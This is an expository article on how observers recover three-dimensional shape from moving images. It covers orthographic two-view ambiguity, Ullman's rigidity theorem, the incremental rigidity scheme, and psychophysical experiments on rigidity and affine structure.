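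The result is another rigid object that produces exactly the same two images when it turns by *φ*. Replacing a 3° turn with a 6° turn gives *z*′ = 0.501*z* + 0.039*x*. This squashes the object to about half its depth and brings its right side slightly forward. The first change is a stretch or squash along the line of sight, and the second is a shear. The shear matters more for larger turns. Replacing 30° with 60° gives *z*′ = 0.577*z* + 0.423*x*. In experiments, however, the object rarely turns more than a few degrees between frames, so the shear is usually negligible.

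Two views therefore leave a *one-parameter family* of rigid shapes, one for each possible size of turn. Adding more dots does not shrink the family, since the formula works for any number of them. Bennett and colleagues also found that no member of the family seems mathematically special, for example by minimising some natural geometric quantity. If an observer sees one definite shape from two views, the observer must be using not only the assumption of rigidity but also a *prior*, a preference for some interpretations over others.

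### What a third view adds

Suppose the original object has dot A at *x* = 1 and depth 2, and dot B at *x* = 0 and depth 1. It turns 3° between the first and second views and another 3° between the second and third. Its squashed twin has the dots at the same *x* positions but at depths 1.041 and 0.501, and it turns 6° between the first two views. To put B in the right place in the third view, the twin must have turned about 12.05° in total since the first view, but that puts A in the wrong place.

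| Horizontal position | First view | Second view | Third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot B, either object | 0 | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Dot A, original object | 1.000 | 1.103 | 1.204 |
| Dot A, squashed twin | 1.000 | 1.103 | 1.195 |

The two objects differ in how much A slows down. In the original, A moves 0.103 and then 0.100, and in the twin it moves 0.103 and then 0.092. Two views are enough to supply *first-order motion information*, which consists of positions and displacements or velocities. A change in velocity is *higher-order motion information*, which requires at least three views. To tell these two objects apart, an observer would have to notice a difference of less than 0.01 in a total movement of about 0.2.

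In 1979 Shimon Ullman proved that three orthographic views of four points that do not all lie in one plane determine the shape of a rigid object and how it turned between views, except for a reflection in depth. The object need not turn about a fixed axis or at a steady speed. The views determine the object's *Euclidean structure*, which consists of its true angles and relative lengths.

In *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision*, Knill and Ramirez-Herran (2007) count equations and unknowns to show why so few points and views are enough to recover a rigid shape. They place one point at the origin and take the first view as the reference. With three points in three views, the eight unknowns are the depths of the other two points and three angles for each of the two later views. Each later view supplies two coordinates for each of those two points, which gives eight equations. Equal numbers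 of equations and unknowns usually leave a finite number of solutions, in this case typically 64. A fourth point adds one unknown depth and four measurements, and the extra equations reduce the solutions to two. They also make accidental rigid solutions very unlikely. Ullman pointed out that if four points are not moving rigidly together, the probability that three views of them will fit a rigid object is zero.

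The two remaining solutions are mirror images in depth. Changing the signs of both *z* and *θ* leaves the displacement equation unchanged. An object with its near and far sides swapped and its rotation reversed therefore looks the same in every orthographic view, so adding more of these views cannot remove the ambiguity.

The theorem assumes perfect measurements, and errors matter much more for some arrangements than for others. In *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points*, Longuet-Higgins (1991) developed a related method for three perspective views. He reports that it is not unduly sensitive to errors in the image positions unless the points are nearly coplanar or the images are very similar. Most structure-from-motion displays come close to the second exception because successive frames of a slowly turning object are very similar, though longer sequences also contain frames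 that differ more.

Bennett and colleagues list several results showing that observers who make stronger assumptions can recover shape from fewer points. If the object turns about a single fixed axis, three views of three points are enough, or five views of two points. If it also turns at a constant speed, four views of two points are enough. In each case, the shape is still determined only up to a reflection. A person who sees a definite shape in a display with fewer than four points therefore does not contradict Ullman's theorem, because they may be assuming more than rigidity.

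### Testing for rigidity with two views

Two views can show that no rigid object fits them, although they cannot determine a rigid object's shape. Ullman noticed that any rotation is equivalent to a turn about some axis in the image plane followed by a turn about the line of sight. The first turn moves all the image points along parallel lines, as in the example, where every dot moves horizontally. The second only rotates the picture. Rigidity can therefore be tested by lining up one dot in the two pictures and rotating the second picture about it. If some rotation makes the paths of the other dots parallel, a family of rigid objects fits, one for each size of the first turn; otherwise, no rigid object could have produced both pictures.

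The test needs at least four points. With one at the origin, the other three have two coordinates in each of two views, making 12 measurements. The unknowns are their nine coordinates in space and the three angles of the rotation, also 12. Two views still do not determine the shape, because no set of measurements fixes the size of the turn. The images therefore depend on only 11 independent quantities, which leaves one equation over. This equation contains only image measurements, so an observer can check it without knowing any depths. Each further point adds three unknowns and four measurements, so it provides another check.

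Bennett and colleagues write this equation in a form that does not require rotating either picture. They measure the dots' positions from the dot at the origin. For any two of the other three dots, they multiply the *x* values together, multiply the *y* values together, and add the two products. In a rigid object, this sum plus the product of the two dots' depths stays constant, so the change in the sum from the first view to the second equals the product of the depths in the first view minus their product in the second. Doing this for every pairing of the three dots, including each dot with itself, gives a three-by-three matrix. If the object is rigid, the matrix comes from two lists of depths, one for each view, and such a matrix always has a determinant of zero.

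Take three dots on an object turning by about 37°, an angle whose cosine is 0.8 and whose sine is 0.6.

| Dot | Depth at first | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (5, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | 5 | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | 5 | (5, 2) | (7, 2) |

Pairing dot 1 with itself gives 16 − 25 = −9, and pairing it with dot 2 gives 12 − 0 = 12. The complete matrix has the rows (−9, 12, 3), (12, 9, 21) and (3, 21, 24), and its determinant is zero. If the third dot had finished at (7, 1) instead, the determinant would have been 234, and no rigid object could have produced the two views.

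A non-rigid object could pass this test by coincidence, but Bennett and colleagues prove that the set of such cases has measure zero. The coincidence would almost never happen in practice, provided that the observer measures precisely and nothing makes parallel paths especially likely. An experimenter can still arrange it on purpose. Todd describes displays in which dots revolve about the same vertical axis at different speeds. The object continually changes shape, but every dot moves horizontally, so any two views are compatible with a rigid object.

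An observer has to relate more than two views to detect this deformation. One method is to measure the horizontal positions of two dots relative to a third and plot one against the other over time. If the object is turning rigidly about a vertical axis, the plotted points lie on an ellipse centred on zero. Three numbers define such an ellipse, so two views leave a family of possible ellipses, three views determine one, and a fourth can test it. With four dots instead of three, the third view already provides a test. These displays are useful because an observer who only compares pairs of views should see them as rigid, however long they run.

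### What two views determine

The members of the two-view family share the object's *affine structure*, its shape up to uniform stretching and shearing. Stretching and shearing keep parallel lines parallel and coplanar points coplanar, but they can change angles and the relative lengths of lines in different directions.

Affine structure can be computed directly from two images. If four dots do not all lie in one plane, the lines from one of them to the other three can serve as edges. The position of a fifth dot relative to the first is then a sum of multiples of these three edges. Orthographic projection preserves such sums, so the same three multiples apply in both images. Each image gives two equations, making four equations for three unknowns. The method does not assume rigidity, so it works even if the object stretches evenly between the views.

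The same approach shows why two views are enough to judge whether four dots lie in a plane. Suppose that in the first image the corner is at (0, 0), two edges end at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a fourth dot is at (1, 1). If the dots are coplanar, the fourth dot's position is half of one edge plus half of the other. If the edges end at (1.8, 0) and (0.3, 2) in the second image, the fourth dot should be at (1.05, 1). If it is anywhere else, it lies outside the plane.

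Two views also determine the ratio of the lengths of two parallel rods, because any stretch or shear changes both lengths by the same factor. They do not determine the ratio for rods in different directions. In the earlier example, a point twice as deep as it was wide looked about as deep as it was wide once the depth was halved. Two views do not determine angles either. If a card has a right-angled vertical fold pointing at the viewer, squashing the card to half its depth opens the fold to about 127°. When the turns are small, the flatter card turning twice as far gives almost the same two images.

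Todd and Bressan (1990) point out in *The perception of 3-dimensional affine structure from minimal apparent motion sequences* that two views can distinguish some shapes that a general affine description would treat as equivalent, because the unknown stretch acts only along the line of sight. If a slightly elongated ball's long axis points at the viewer, two views separated by a small turn can't distinguish it from a sphere, since the difference in shape could equally be a difference in the size of the turn. If the long axis is slanted, two views can distinguish them. An experimenter can therefore change which information a task requires by changing only the object's orientation.

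### What perspective adds

In *perspective projection*, the lines of sight meet at the eye or camera, so the image of an object shrinks as the object moves away. This shrinking gives some information about depth that orthographic images lack. In the earlier example, the dot at depth 2 moves 0.055 units farther from the viewer as it turns 3°, and the matching dot at depth 1.041 moves 0.110 units farther as it turns 6°. If the axis is 20 units from the eye, the first dot's height in the image shrinks by 0.31% and the second's by 0.58%. At 200 units, the heights shrink by only 0.03% and 0.06%.

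Christopher Longuet-Higgins showed in 1981 how a computer could use such differences. His method takes two perspective pictures with at least eight points matched between them and recovers the relative position of the two cameras, then the depth of every point. It leaves the overall scale unknown, because a scene twice as large, with the cameras twice as far away and twice as far apart, would give the same pictures. Even with perspective, two images of a textured surface can have more than one interpretation, but never more than three, if the surface is a plane or belongs to a special class of curved surfaces (Longuet-Higgins, 1987). Two images of only five points generally have two interpretations.

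Experimenters can avoid this extra information by drawing their displays in orthographic projection, so that the two-view limits apply exactly.

### Which tasks need a third view

These limits can distinguish an observer who uses only first-order information from one who combines three or more views. The first should do well on tasks that need two views and badly on tasks that need three. But observers can sometimes answer correctly on the second kind of task without using the third view. Suppose an observer must choose the longer of two rods, and one rod is longer in the image and its ends also differ more in how far they move. For small turns, that rod is longer in every member of the two-view family, so the observer could choose correctly without knowing the true depth. The comparison tests whether the observer uses the third view only when one rod has the longer image and the other shows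 the greater difference in movement.

Better performance with more frames does not prove that an observer uses higher-order information either. An observer who detects a deformation in 30% of two-view displays would detect it 76% of the time given four independent pairs of views, even without ever relating three views to one another. Todd therefore argues that performance must improve by more than this to count as evidence for such information.

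The table gives the minimum number of orthographic views an ideal observer needs for each task. It follows Todd and Bressan's analysis for most tasks and assumes small turns and enough visible points.

| Task | Views required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting most non-rigid motion | 2 | No rotation of the picture makes the paths parallel |
| Detecting non-rigid motion with parallel paths | 3 | Every pair of views fits some rigid object |
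| Judging whether points are coplanar | 2 | Stretching and shearing preserve planes |
| Comparing the lengths of parallel lines | 2 | Both lengths change by the same factor |
| Ranking points by depth, up to a reversal | 2 | A stretch in depth preserves their order |
| Comparing lengths in different directions | 3 | The scale of depth relative to width is unknown |
| Measuring the angle between two surfaces | 3 | A stretch in depth changes the angle |
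| Telling an object from its mirror image in depth | No number is enough | The mirror image turning the other way looks identical |

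## The rigidity assumption and its first tests

In 1953 the psychologists Hans Wallach and D. N. O'Connell used a lamp to cast the shadow of a bent wire figure onto a translucent screen. Viewers saw a flat pattern of lines while the wire was still, but a solid figure rotating in depth once it began to turn. Wallach and O'Connell named this the *kinetic depth effect*. Choi and colleagues note that Wolfgang Metzger had already found something similar in the shadows of upright rods on a rotating disc.

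Some turning objects did not produce the effect. When a horizontal rod turned about a vertical axis, its shadow changed in length but not direction, and people saw a flat line growing and shrinking. When the rod was tilted, its shadow changed in both length and direction, and they saw a rod of fixed length turning in depth.

In his 1979 demonstrations, Shimon Ullman scattered dots over an imaginary cylinder and displayed only their orthographic images, with no lines. A single frame looked like a rectangle filled with random dots, but people saw the cylinder as soon as it turned. They could even see two transparent cylinders turning relative to each other. A still frame contained nothing they could recognise and no way to tell which dots belonged together, so they must have inferred the shape from the motion.

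Ullman proposed that a visual system could choose one interpretation by assuming rigidity. Many objects are rigid, and everything stationary moves rigidly relative to an observer who walks past it. His theorem also implies that non-rigid motion almost never fits a rigid object by accident, so a rigid interpretation, if the system finds one, is probably correct. This is a good argument that assuming rigidity would work, but it doesn't show that people make that assumption.

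### Three claims about rigidity

"Rigidity assumption" can refer to at least three claims. Ullman's original *strict claim* is that the visual system always adopts a rigid interpretation when there is exactly one. The *preference claim* is that the visual system favours the interpretation in which the object deforms least. The *by-product claim* is that the visual system computes something else, such as depth from image speed, and people see a rigid object when the computed object happens to keep its shape.

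| Claim | If a rigid object fits the image | If no rigid object fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | People see a rigid object | No prediction |
| Preference | People usually see a rigid object, unless other preferences or an earlier percept prevail | People see the object that deforms least |
| By-product | People see a rigid object only if the other computation yields an unchanging shape | People may still see a rigid object, if the other computation yields one |

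The strict claim requires the visual system to find out whether a rigid interpretation exists. Todd (1982), in *Visual Information About Rigid and Nonrigid Motion*, describes one way to do this for an object turning about a fixed axis. In orthographic projection, each point on the object traces an ellipse. If the object is rigid, the ellipses all have the same tilt, proportions and period, and their short axes lie along one line. If any of these conditions fails, the object is deforming. A visual system that used this test would detect rigidity instead of assuming it.

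The strict claim also can't explain how people see shape in things that bend, stretch and flow. Takeichi, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found in *Perception of nonrigid structures from motion using tracking image gradient vectors* that people can even judge how thick a flowing liquid is from moving dots. The preference claim covers such cases. For rigid objects, the two claims would make the same prediction if the visual system could search every interpretation and had no competing preferences, because a rigid interpretation has the least possible deformation. They differ when the search is limited or other preferences also count.

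Rigidity could be a by-product of a simple calculation. When an object turns about a vertical axis, a dot's horizontal speed in the image equals its depth relative to the axis multiplied by the turning speed. An observer could therefore divide each dot's image speed by a guess at the turning speed to get its depth, without comparing any distances. Suppose a dot is one unit from the axis. If the guess is correct, the dot's calculated distance from the axis stays at one unit throughout the turn. If the guess is twice the true speed, every calculated depth is half what it should be. The dot then appears half a unit from the axis when it is nearest the viewer and one unit away when it reaches the side, so a rigid object would seem to stretch as it turned.

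Sperling and his colleagues (1989) proposed a rule of this kind for a task in which people identified surfaces from moving dots. The rule finds where the image velocity is highest and lowest, then assigns depths in proportion to velocity. They also extracted the motion at the six most informative places and showed it in patches that looked flat. People who labelled the directions of motion in these patches did as well as people who identified the solid shapes, so people can answer correctly about shape without a rigid interpretation. In *Misperceptions of angular velocities influence the perception of rigidity*, Domini, Caudek and Proffitt (1997) ran three experiments on whether people misjudge turning speed and four on whether this influences how they judge rigidity, and concluded that it does.

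### Changing an internal model as little as possible

Ullman himself soon developed a version of the preference claim. Earlier algorithms based on rigidity could go badly wrong when the image measurements contained small errors, and most gave no useful answer for an object that deformed. People need to watch for longer than the theorem requires, but they cope with considerable deformation. Ullman (1983), in *Maximizing Rigidity*, which appeared as a journal article in 1984, therefore proposed the *incremental rigidity scheme*. It keeps a model of the object and updates it with each new view:

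1. Start with a position in space for every dot. If nothing else indicates depth, put all the dots at the same depth, so that the model is flat.
2. Take the next view and match its dots to those in the model. The view gives each dot's new horizontal and vertical position, but not its new depth.
3. Choose the new depths that change the distances between the dots as little as possible.
4. Replace the old model with the new one and return to the second step.

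To measure the change in the third step, the scheme adds up a penalty for every pair of dots:

*D* = Σ (*l* − *l*′)² / *l*³

Here *l* is the distance between the two dots in the old model and *l*′ is their distance in the new one. Dividing by the cube of *l* gives more weight to nearby pairs, which are more likely to belong to the same object. If two pairs change by the same amount but one is twice as far apart, that pair adds an eighth as much to the total.

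The simplest example is a rod with a dot at each end. Suppose the rod is five units long and turns about a vertical axis.

| View | Width in the image | True difference in depth | Difference in depth in the model | Length in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The model starts flat, so its rod is three units long. In the second view the dots are four units apart in the image, and no choice of depths can make the rod shorter than that. The smallest change is to lengthen the rod to four units and leave it flat. In the third view it lengthens to five. In the fourth, the image shrinks again, and the model can keep the rod at five units by placing the dots three units apart in depth, which is correct up to a reflection.

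A rigid rod fits all four views, but the model's rod grew over the first three because the scheme compares each view only with its current model and does not search for a single shape that fits the whole sequence. Someone whose vision worked this way would briefly see a rigid object as rubbery.

The scheme therefore predicts that the perceived shape should become more accurate over an extended time and should depend on the shape seen just before. An initial model that is too flat does little harm, because later views usually stretch it to the right depth. But when the initial model is about twice as deep as the object, the scheme often settles on a stretched, slightly deforming shape.

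### Three dots and a hundred small turns

In *The perceptual buildup of three-dimensional structure from motion*, Hildreth, Grzywacz and colleagues (1990) tested both predictions with displays of only three dots. The dots rotated about a common axis in steps of 1.5°, with a new frame about every 33 milliseconds. When the dots stopped, the observer pressed a button to show which one lay between the other two in depth. The correct answer was the same even if the observer saw the arrangement reversed in depth. Guessing would give 33% correct. The observers were the researchers themselves, and they received no feedback.

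An observer might find the middle dot without seeing depth. A dot close to the axis hardly moves, for instance, so the researchers placed no dots there. In the first experiment they also tilted the axis by 10° and selected 81 arrangements in which the correct dot was equally often the fastest, the slowest and the one in between. One observer's performance improved with rotation up to 30°, which took about three quarters of a second, and the other's improved up to 45°.

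The second experiment used a vertical axis and varied how far apart the dots were in depth. At the largest separation some observers reached 90% correct, while at the smallest they were guessing. Observers were often within about 15% of their best level after a turn of 6°, then improved more slowly up to 30 or 45°. But with a vertical axis the middle dot in depth also moves at the middle speed. The researchers did not notice this at first. When they later used speed on purpose, they did substantially better, which suggests they had not been relying on it alone. They also pointed out that people need at most about a fifth of a second to measure an image speed, whereas performance improved for most of a second.

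The improvement fits Ullman's scheme, but longer viewing time may not be the cause, because longer displays also showed a larger rotation. In a small follow-up, the dots retraced their paths so that observers saw the same rotation three times, and performance did not improve significantly. The task also did not require observers to recover the full shape, since two views are in principle enough to rank dots by depth.

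In another experiment the researchers shifted every dot at random in each frame, enough to make the movement visibly erratic. Performance fell but stayed above chance, even with typical shifts of a sixth of a degree of visual angle. An observer who relied on precise velocities and accelerations at each moment should have failed, but one who combined rough estimates over many frames, as the scheme does, could succeed.

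The final experiment tested whether earlier percepts affect performance. A different arrangement of dots turned first, and its last frame coincided with the first frame of the test, so the dots did not jump. In one condition this earlier arrangement was four to five times as deep as the test arrangement, with the dots in a random depth order. Performance then dropped sharply for test turns of 6 and 15°, but not for 30 or 45°. The effect lasted about half a second for two observers and over a second for the third. When the earlier arrangement ended flat, performance dropped slightly, and only for the 6° turn. When the test arrangement first rotated about the line of sight, which reveals no depth, performance did not drop significantly.

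Hildreth and colleagues took this as some evidence that one perceived shape constrains the next. The two control conditions also included a sudden change of motion, so the change itself does not explain the drop. But the dots in the deep arrangement moved much faster than the others and often in a misleading order. This might also have misled an observer who only averaged speeds over half a second, and the controls would have misled that observer less. People also escaped from the stretched shape within about a second, whereas the scheme typically stays in it indefinitely.

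In computer simulations, three versions of the scheme eventually ranked the dots almost perfectly, whereas people improved faster at the start but levelled off well below that. One of Ullman's own versions, which adjusts its previous model as well as computing a new one, came closest to human performance and matched it fairly well for turns of up to about 90°. A version based on velocities instead of positions was less stable. In *The Incremental Rigidity Scheme for Recovering Structure from Motion* (1985), Norberto Grzywacz and Ellen Hildreth had already found that such versions quickly give a rough estimate of the shape but do not keep it reliably. The simulations of the position-based versions also used 10° turns between views, because small steps make the scheme less accurate, whereas the human observers had seen 1.5° steps. The general idea of an accumulating model received some support,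 but no version of the scheme matched human performance throughout.

### Must image points follow points on the object?

Ullman's theorem and his scheme also assume that each moving point in the image is the projection of one fixed point on the object. Computer displays of dots usually satisfy this assumption, so experiments that use them cannot test it. In *Perception of Structure From Motion*, Todd (1985) called it projective correspondence and set out to violate it.

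In Todd's first experiment, 100 dots lay on a flat surface that tilted back and forth. At every new frame, some jumped to random places on the surface. He and two students estimated how far the surface was turning. Their estimates were accurate when no dots jumped, and still reasonably accurate when only 12% kept their places from one frame to the next. When every dot jumped, they saw almost no rotation, and the display looked like a swarm of flies.

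These results do not show that people can do without correspondence. The jumping dots moved much farther than the others, so the visual system could have ignored large movements and used the rest. To prevent this, Todd let the dots shift only a short distance across the surface, in random directions. Observers now did well even when every dot shifted at every frame, and the dots looked like luminous ants crawling over a turning surface. He suggested that the visual system averages the movements of neighbouring dots, which cancels the random parts and leaves the movement the dots share. This averaging could restore the correspondence before any later process needed it.

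Outlines are harder to explain away, because the outline of a smooth solid marks where the line of sight just grazes its surface, and so belongs to different surface points as the object turns. It can even move in the opposite direction to the surface points it currently passes through. Wallach and O'Connell had reported that the shadows of such objects gave little impression of depth, and Marr had attributed this to the lack of fixed correspondence between outline and surface points. Todd tested this explanation with the silhouette of a cigar-shaped solid turning back and forth through 90°. People who did not know what it was saw an elastic disc stretching in the plane of the screen. But when a second solid intersected the first and turned with it, everyone saw a solid object rotating in depth. Some described it as a blimp, a fish or a torpedo, and they could not see it as elastic even when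 they tried.

Two further displays showed the cigar shape alone, once with smooth shading and once with 75 to 100 small squares on its surface. Todd redrew the squares in new random places for every frame, so viewers couldn't follow any square from one frame to the next. Everyone saw a rigid solid turning in both displays. Shading and texture suggest some depth in a still picture too, but the stills were misleading, and a cigar pointing at the viewer, for example, looked more like a sphere. Motion must have helped people see all the pictures as one rigid object.

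These last displays were informal demonstrations, and Todd reports what observers said without counting answers, but the effects were evidently strong. They show that people can see a rigid object in displays where Ullman's scheme would fail at its second step, matching the dots. If the visual system does prefer rigid objects, it must have some way of applying that preference besides comparing the distances between tracked points.

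### Rigid interpretations that people did not take

The lone silhouette also counts against the strict claim, because people saw an elastic disc even though a rigid solid fits the silhouette. A defender could answer that a visual system that needs corresponding points would never have found the rigid interpretation. For Wallach and O'Connell's horizontal rod, a defender could instead answer that there was no unique rigid interpretation, because any rod at least as long as the longest shadow would fit if it turned at a suitably uneven speed.

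Displays of dots and lines are better suited to testing the claim. Hildreth and colleagues cite several reports of rigid objects that appeared to distort, including a 1984 paper by Myron Braunstein and George Andersen whose title calls it "a counterexample to the rigidity assumption". In 1985 Edward Adelson described objects whose images alternate between long and compact as they turn. People tend to see a compact image as a compact object rather than a long object viewed from an unusual angle, so such objects seem to change shape continuously. In Hildreth and her colleagues' own displays, the three dots sometimes seemed to move independently after long turns, even though the observers had designed the displays and knew that the arrangement was rigid.

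In the 1990s, Pawan Sinha and Tomaso Poggio made a rigid wire figure of a person and rotated it back and forth about a vertical axis. Observers saw a person walking, with limbs that moved relative to one another, even though the image was consistent with a single rigid object.

A familiar figure suited Sinha and Poggio, who were mainly interested in how learning affects perception. But as Choi and colleagues point out, it weakens the display as a test of how people recover unfamiliar shapes. Observers could recognise the figure as a person, and people may have a specialised process for seeing the movements of living things. A defender of the rigidity assumption can therefore say that the visual system assumes rigidity unless it recognises something that normally moves in another way.

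That reply abandons the strict claim by dropping the word "always". It also leaves some cases unexplained. Nobody has learned that three dots should drift apart, and the objects Adelson described seem to deform because of the proportions of their images. The preference claim can account for all these cases if the preference for rigidity competes with others, including preferences for familiar movements and compact shapes. But the claim is then harder to test, because its defenders can explain each new exception by adding another preference. To make a firm prediction, they have to specify the preferences and their strengths before seeing the results.

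Choi and colleagues tested one such preference with an unfamiliar object, a large upright ellipsoid with a narrow part sticking out. The ellipsoid turned 25° to each side while the part grew shorter and longer, so no rigid object exactly matched the simulated change. In separate sessions, five observers judged whether the part changed orientation and whether it changed length. Over some range of length changes, each observer reported the illusory change of orientation more often than the real change of length. In a second experiment, where the part's silhouette was also visible, people tended to see the part as rigidly attached to the body at the wrong angle.

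The researchers attribute this to a bias towards objects made of rigid parts, which suits a world full of animals with jointed limbs. They distinguish it from a general preference for minimal deformation, because a swinging part and a growing part both make the object non-rigid. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, because Ullman's measure gives extra weight to nearby points and so penalises changes within a small part more than equal changes in the part's distance from the rest of the object. Some version of the measure might therefore also favour a swinging part over a growing one.

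The by-product claim is also consistent with the counterexamples, because it does not require rigid objects to look rigid. An observer who misjudges the turning speed would see some rigid objects stretch. To distinguish this observer from one who prefers the least deformation, an experimenter has to measure how much depth people see as well as whether they see a rigid object.

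## What observers recover: affine shape and rules of thumb

An experimenter can test whether people share the limits of an ideal observer with only two views by giving them some tasks that need two views and others that need a third, and seeing where their performance drops sharply. If the experimenter also adds more frames, people who combine three or more views should improve on the harder tasks, while people who compare pairs of views should gain much less.

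### Seeing a solid object in two frames

In 1980, Joseph Lappin, Jason Doner and Brian Kottas showed that two frames can give a convincing impression of a solid object. Todd recalls that many researchers believed this was impossible when Ullman published his theorem in 1979. The experiment alternated two frames of dots on a turning sphere and added noise by varying how many dots in one frame had a match in the other. People could tell different amounts of noise apart. But the displays had exaggerated perspective, and two perspective views can in principle determine an object's full shape, so the experiment did not show what people could do with two orthographic views.

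Braunstein, Hoffman and Pollick (1990), in *Discriminating rigid from nonrigid motion*, tested observers with two orthographic views of four points, the theoretical minimum for detecting non-rigid motion. In the rigid displays, all the dots turned about the same axis. In the non-rigid displays, each dot turned by the same angle but about its own axis. Observers therefore could not tell the displays apart from the path of a single dot and had to relate the dots to one another. The distances between dots on the screen also changed by about the same amount in both kinds of display.

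Four of the six observers did better than chance with four dots, and all six did with five. The researchers measured performance as *d*′, which corrects for any bias towards one answer. A *d*′ of 0 means guessing, and a *d*′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct for someone with no bias. The average for four dots was 0.51, or about 60% correct. People can do this task with four dots, the theoretical minimum, but not well. The observers reported that it took careful attention.

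In a later experiment, the observers had to say whether any four dots in a display moved rigidly together. Adding a stray dot to a rigid group of four cut the average *d*′ from 0.97 to 0.54. People seemed to notice whether a whole display departed from rigidity, but they were poor at searching it for a rigid group. This result makes it less likely that the visual system uses rigidity to decide which dots belong to the same object.

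Two-frame displays also need suitable timing and spacing. According to Todd, they work best when the frames alternate continuously and each new frame appears at least 200 milliseconds after the last. The dots must move far enough for viewers to notice, but not so far that viewers lose track of which dot is which. Connected lines and dense dots on a smooth surface look more coherent than dots scattered through a volume. An experimenter who chooses a pair of frames badly could easily conclude, wrongly, that people need more than two.

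### Why more frames can help an observer who uses only pairs

Braunstein and colleagues also varied the number of views, and average *d*′ roughly tripled as it rose from two to six. They attributed the improvement to greater deformation in the non-rigid displays rather than to observers combining views. Each dot in those displays took a new axis at every step, so the distances between dots varied more in longer sequences. Observers recognised the rigid displays equally often at every length, and with more views they made fewer mistakes only on the non-rigid ones.

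Even when the deformation stays the same, a longer sequence offers more chances to notice it, as in the earlier example with four pairs of views. In general, if an observer detects it in one pair with probability *p*, the probability of detecting it in at least one of *n* independent pairs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the observer notices the deformation 20% of the time in a two-frame display. An eight-frame display contains seven successive pairs. The observer misses the deformation in all seven with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, and so detects it about 79% of the time.

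The pairs of frames in a long sequence may also differ in quality. *The visual perception of rigid motion from constant flow fields* (Perotti, Todd and Norman, 1996) gives the example of an object that turns 0.1° per frame at 100 frames a second. The full sequence looks convincingly solid, but two successive frames alternating at that rate would not, because the movement is too small and too fast to see. To show that people use higher-order information, an experimenter has to show that they do better with the full sequence than with any two of its frames, including frames far apart.

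### Lengths, angles and flat surfaces

Todd and Bressan compared four tasks, each using two to eight frames played back and forth until the observer answered. In the first task, people judged which of two rods in different directions was longer in space. The longer rod had the shorter image on half the trials, so always choosing the longer image would have given chance performance. Choosing the faster-moving rod would also have given chance performance. People were right 62% of the time when one rod was 10% longer and 79% when it was 30% longer. More frames made no significant difference.

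In the second task, people judged whether the angle between two lines was larger or smaller than a right angle. In the third, they chose which of two folded figures was actually flat, and in the fourth, which of two rods was changing length as the figure turned.

| Task | Views an ideal observer needs | Difference needed for 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing rods in different directions | 3 | about 25% in length |
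| Judging an angle between lines | 3 | 36° |
| Telling a flat figure from a folded one | 2 | 2.6° |
| Detecting a rod that changes length | 2 | about 2% per frame |

Going from two to eight frames improved performance by 5 percentage points for angles and 9 for flatness. It did not significantly improve detection of the changing rod, even though the rod's total change grew with every frame, reaching 23% over eight frames when the rate was 3% per frame. People were apparently comparing neighbouring frames rather than the first with the last.

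Todd and Bressan also calculated how well someone would compare the rods using only two views and a guess at how far the object had turned. No fixed guess reproduced the observed scores. But someone who guessed at random on each trial would have been right 60% of the time for the smaller difference and 82% for the larger, close to the observed 62% and 79%.

The tasks that produced 36° and 2.6° differ in more than the number of views they require. A flat figure is a special case, and even someone who could measure every angle might find departures from flatness easy to notice. A 1991 experiment by James Todd and Farley Norman avoids this problem because people made the same judgement throughout. By Todd's account, they showed people part of a turning ellipsoid through a round window that hid its outline, and asked whether the ellipsoid was stretched or squashed compared with a sphere.

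The axis of stretching or squashing began parallel to the line of sight. The ellipsoid then turned in steps of 4 or 6° over eight frames, so the axis had slanted by 28 or 42° by the end. Other displays contained only the first two frames or only the last two. People did about as well with the last two frames as with all eight, but far worse with the first two.

An observer who uses pairs of views should show this pattern, because two views reveal such a stretch only when its axis is slanted. The eight-frame sequence contained a better pair than the first, and people gained nothing measurable from the other frames. If Todd and Norman had compared the eight frames only with the first pair, they might have concluded that people needed more than two views.

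People do not use all the information available in two views. Todd mentions experiments in which people had difficulty judging which of two moving dots was closer to a turning plane, although stretching the scene in depth would not change the answer. People also detect slight curvature more easily along the axis of rotation than across it. The evidence supports the claim that people's judgements rarely depend on anything beyond affine structure, but not the stronger claim that they recover all of it.

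### Deformations that no pair of views exposes

If people compare only pairs of images, a figure that deforms greatly should look rigid as long as every pair fits a rigid object. Norman and Todd tested this prediction in *The perceptual analysis of structure from motion for rotating objects* (1993). They made wire figures with 12 corners and turned them through a full circle in 100 frames. Before each step of the turn, they stretched or squashed the figure slightly, either along the line of sight or horizontally across it, and these changes accumulated. In one typical display with medium deformation, a corner's distance from the axis varied between about 3.6 and 8 centimetres.

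Five observers, including the two researchers, rated the figures from 1 for pure deformation to 9 for pure rigid rotation. Figures stretched along the line of sight looked perfectly rigid at every strength of deformation tested, although they seemed to turn at an uneven speed. No rigid object could have produced these images. A computer algorithm that used three views at a time detected the deformation even when the setting for its strength was less than a fiftieth of the lowest used in the experiment.

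Figures stretched across the line of sight looked increasingly non-rigid. Every dot still moved horizontally and every pair of views still fitted a rigid object, so the pairwise account predicted that these figures would look rigid too. The observers were evidently using some information from three or more views.

The two kinds of stretching change the dots' speeds differently, which offers a clue. Stretching a figure along the line of sight changes its points' distances from the viewer without moving their images. During the next small turn, the image displacements all grow by roughly the same factor, as if the figure had turned faster. Stretching the figure across the line of sight pushes the images outwards from the axis, so dots already moving outwards speed up and those moving inwards slow down.

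Norman and Todd tested this difference by changing the dots' speeds directly. In some displays all the dots sped up and slowed down together, while in others some dots sped up as the rest slowed down. Both kinds of display departed from ordinary rotation by the same total amount. Observers rated the displays as much more rigid when the dots changed speed together, even if the size of the change varied randomly from dot to dot and no rigid object could fit the motion. People therefore seem to notice whether dots are speeding up or slowing down, but not by how much.

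Hogervorst, Kappers and Koenderink offered another explanation for the stretching results. They used the plot described earlier, in which the horizontal positions of two dots relative to a third trace an ellipse centred on zero if the object is rigid. Their *tolerance analysis* measures how far the plotted points are from the best-fitting ellipse. Real observers measure positions imperfectly, so they should miss small deviations even if they combine every frame.

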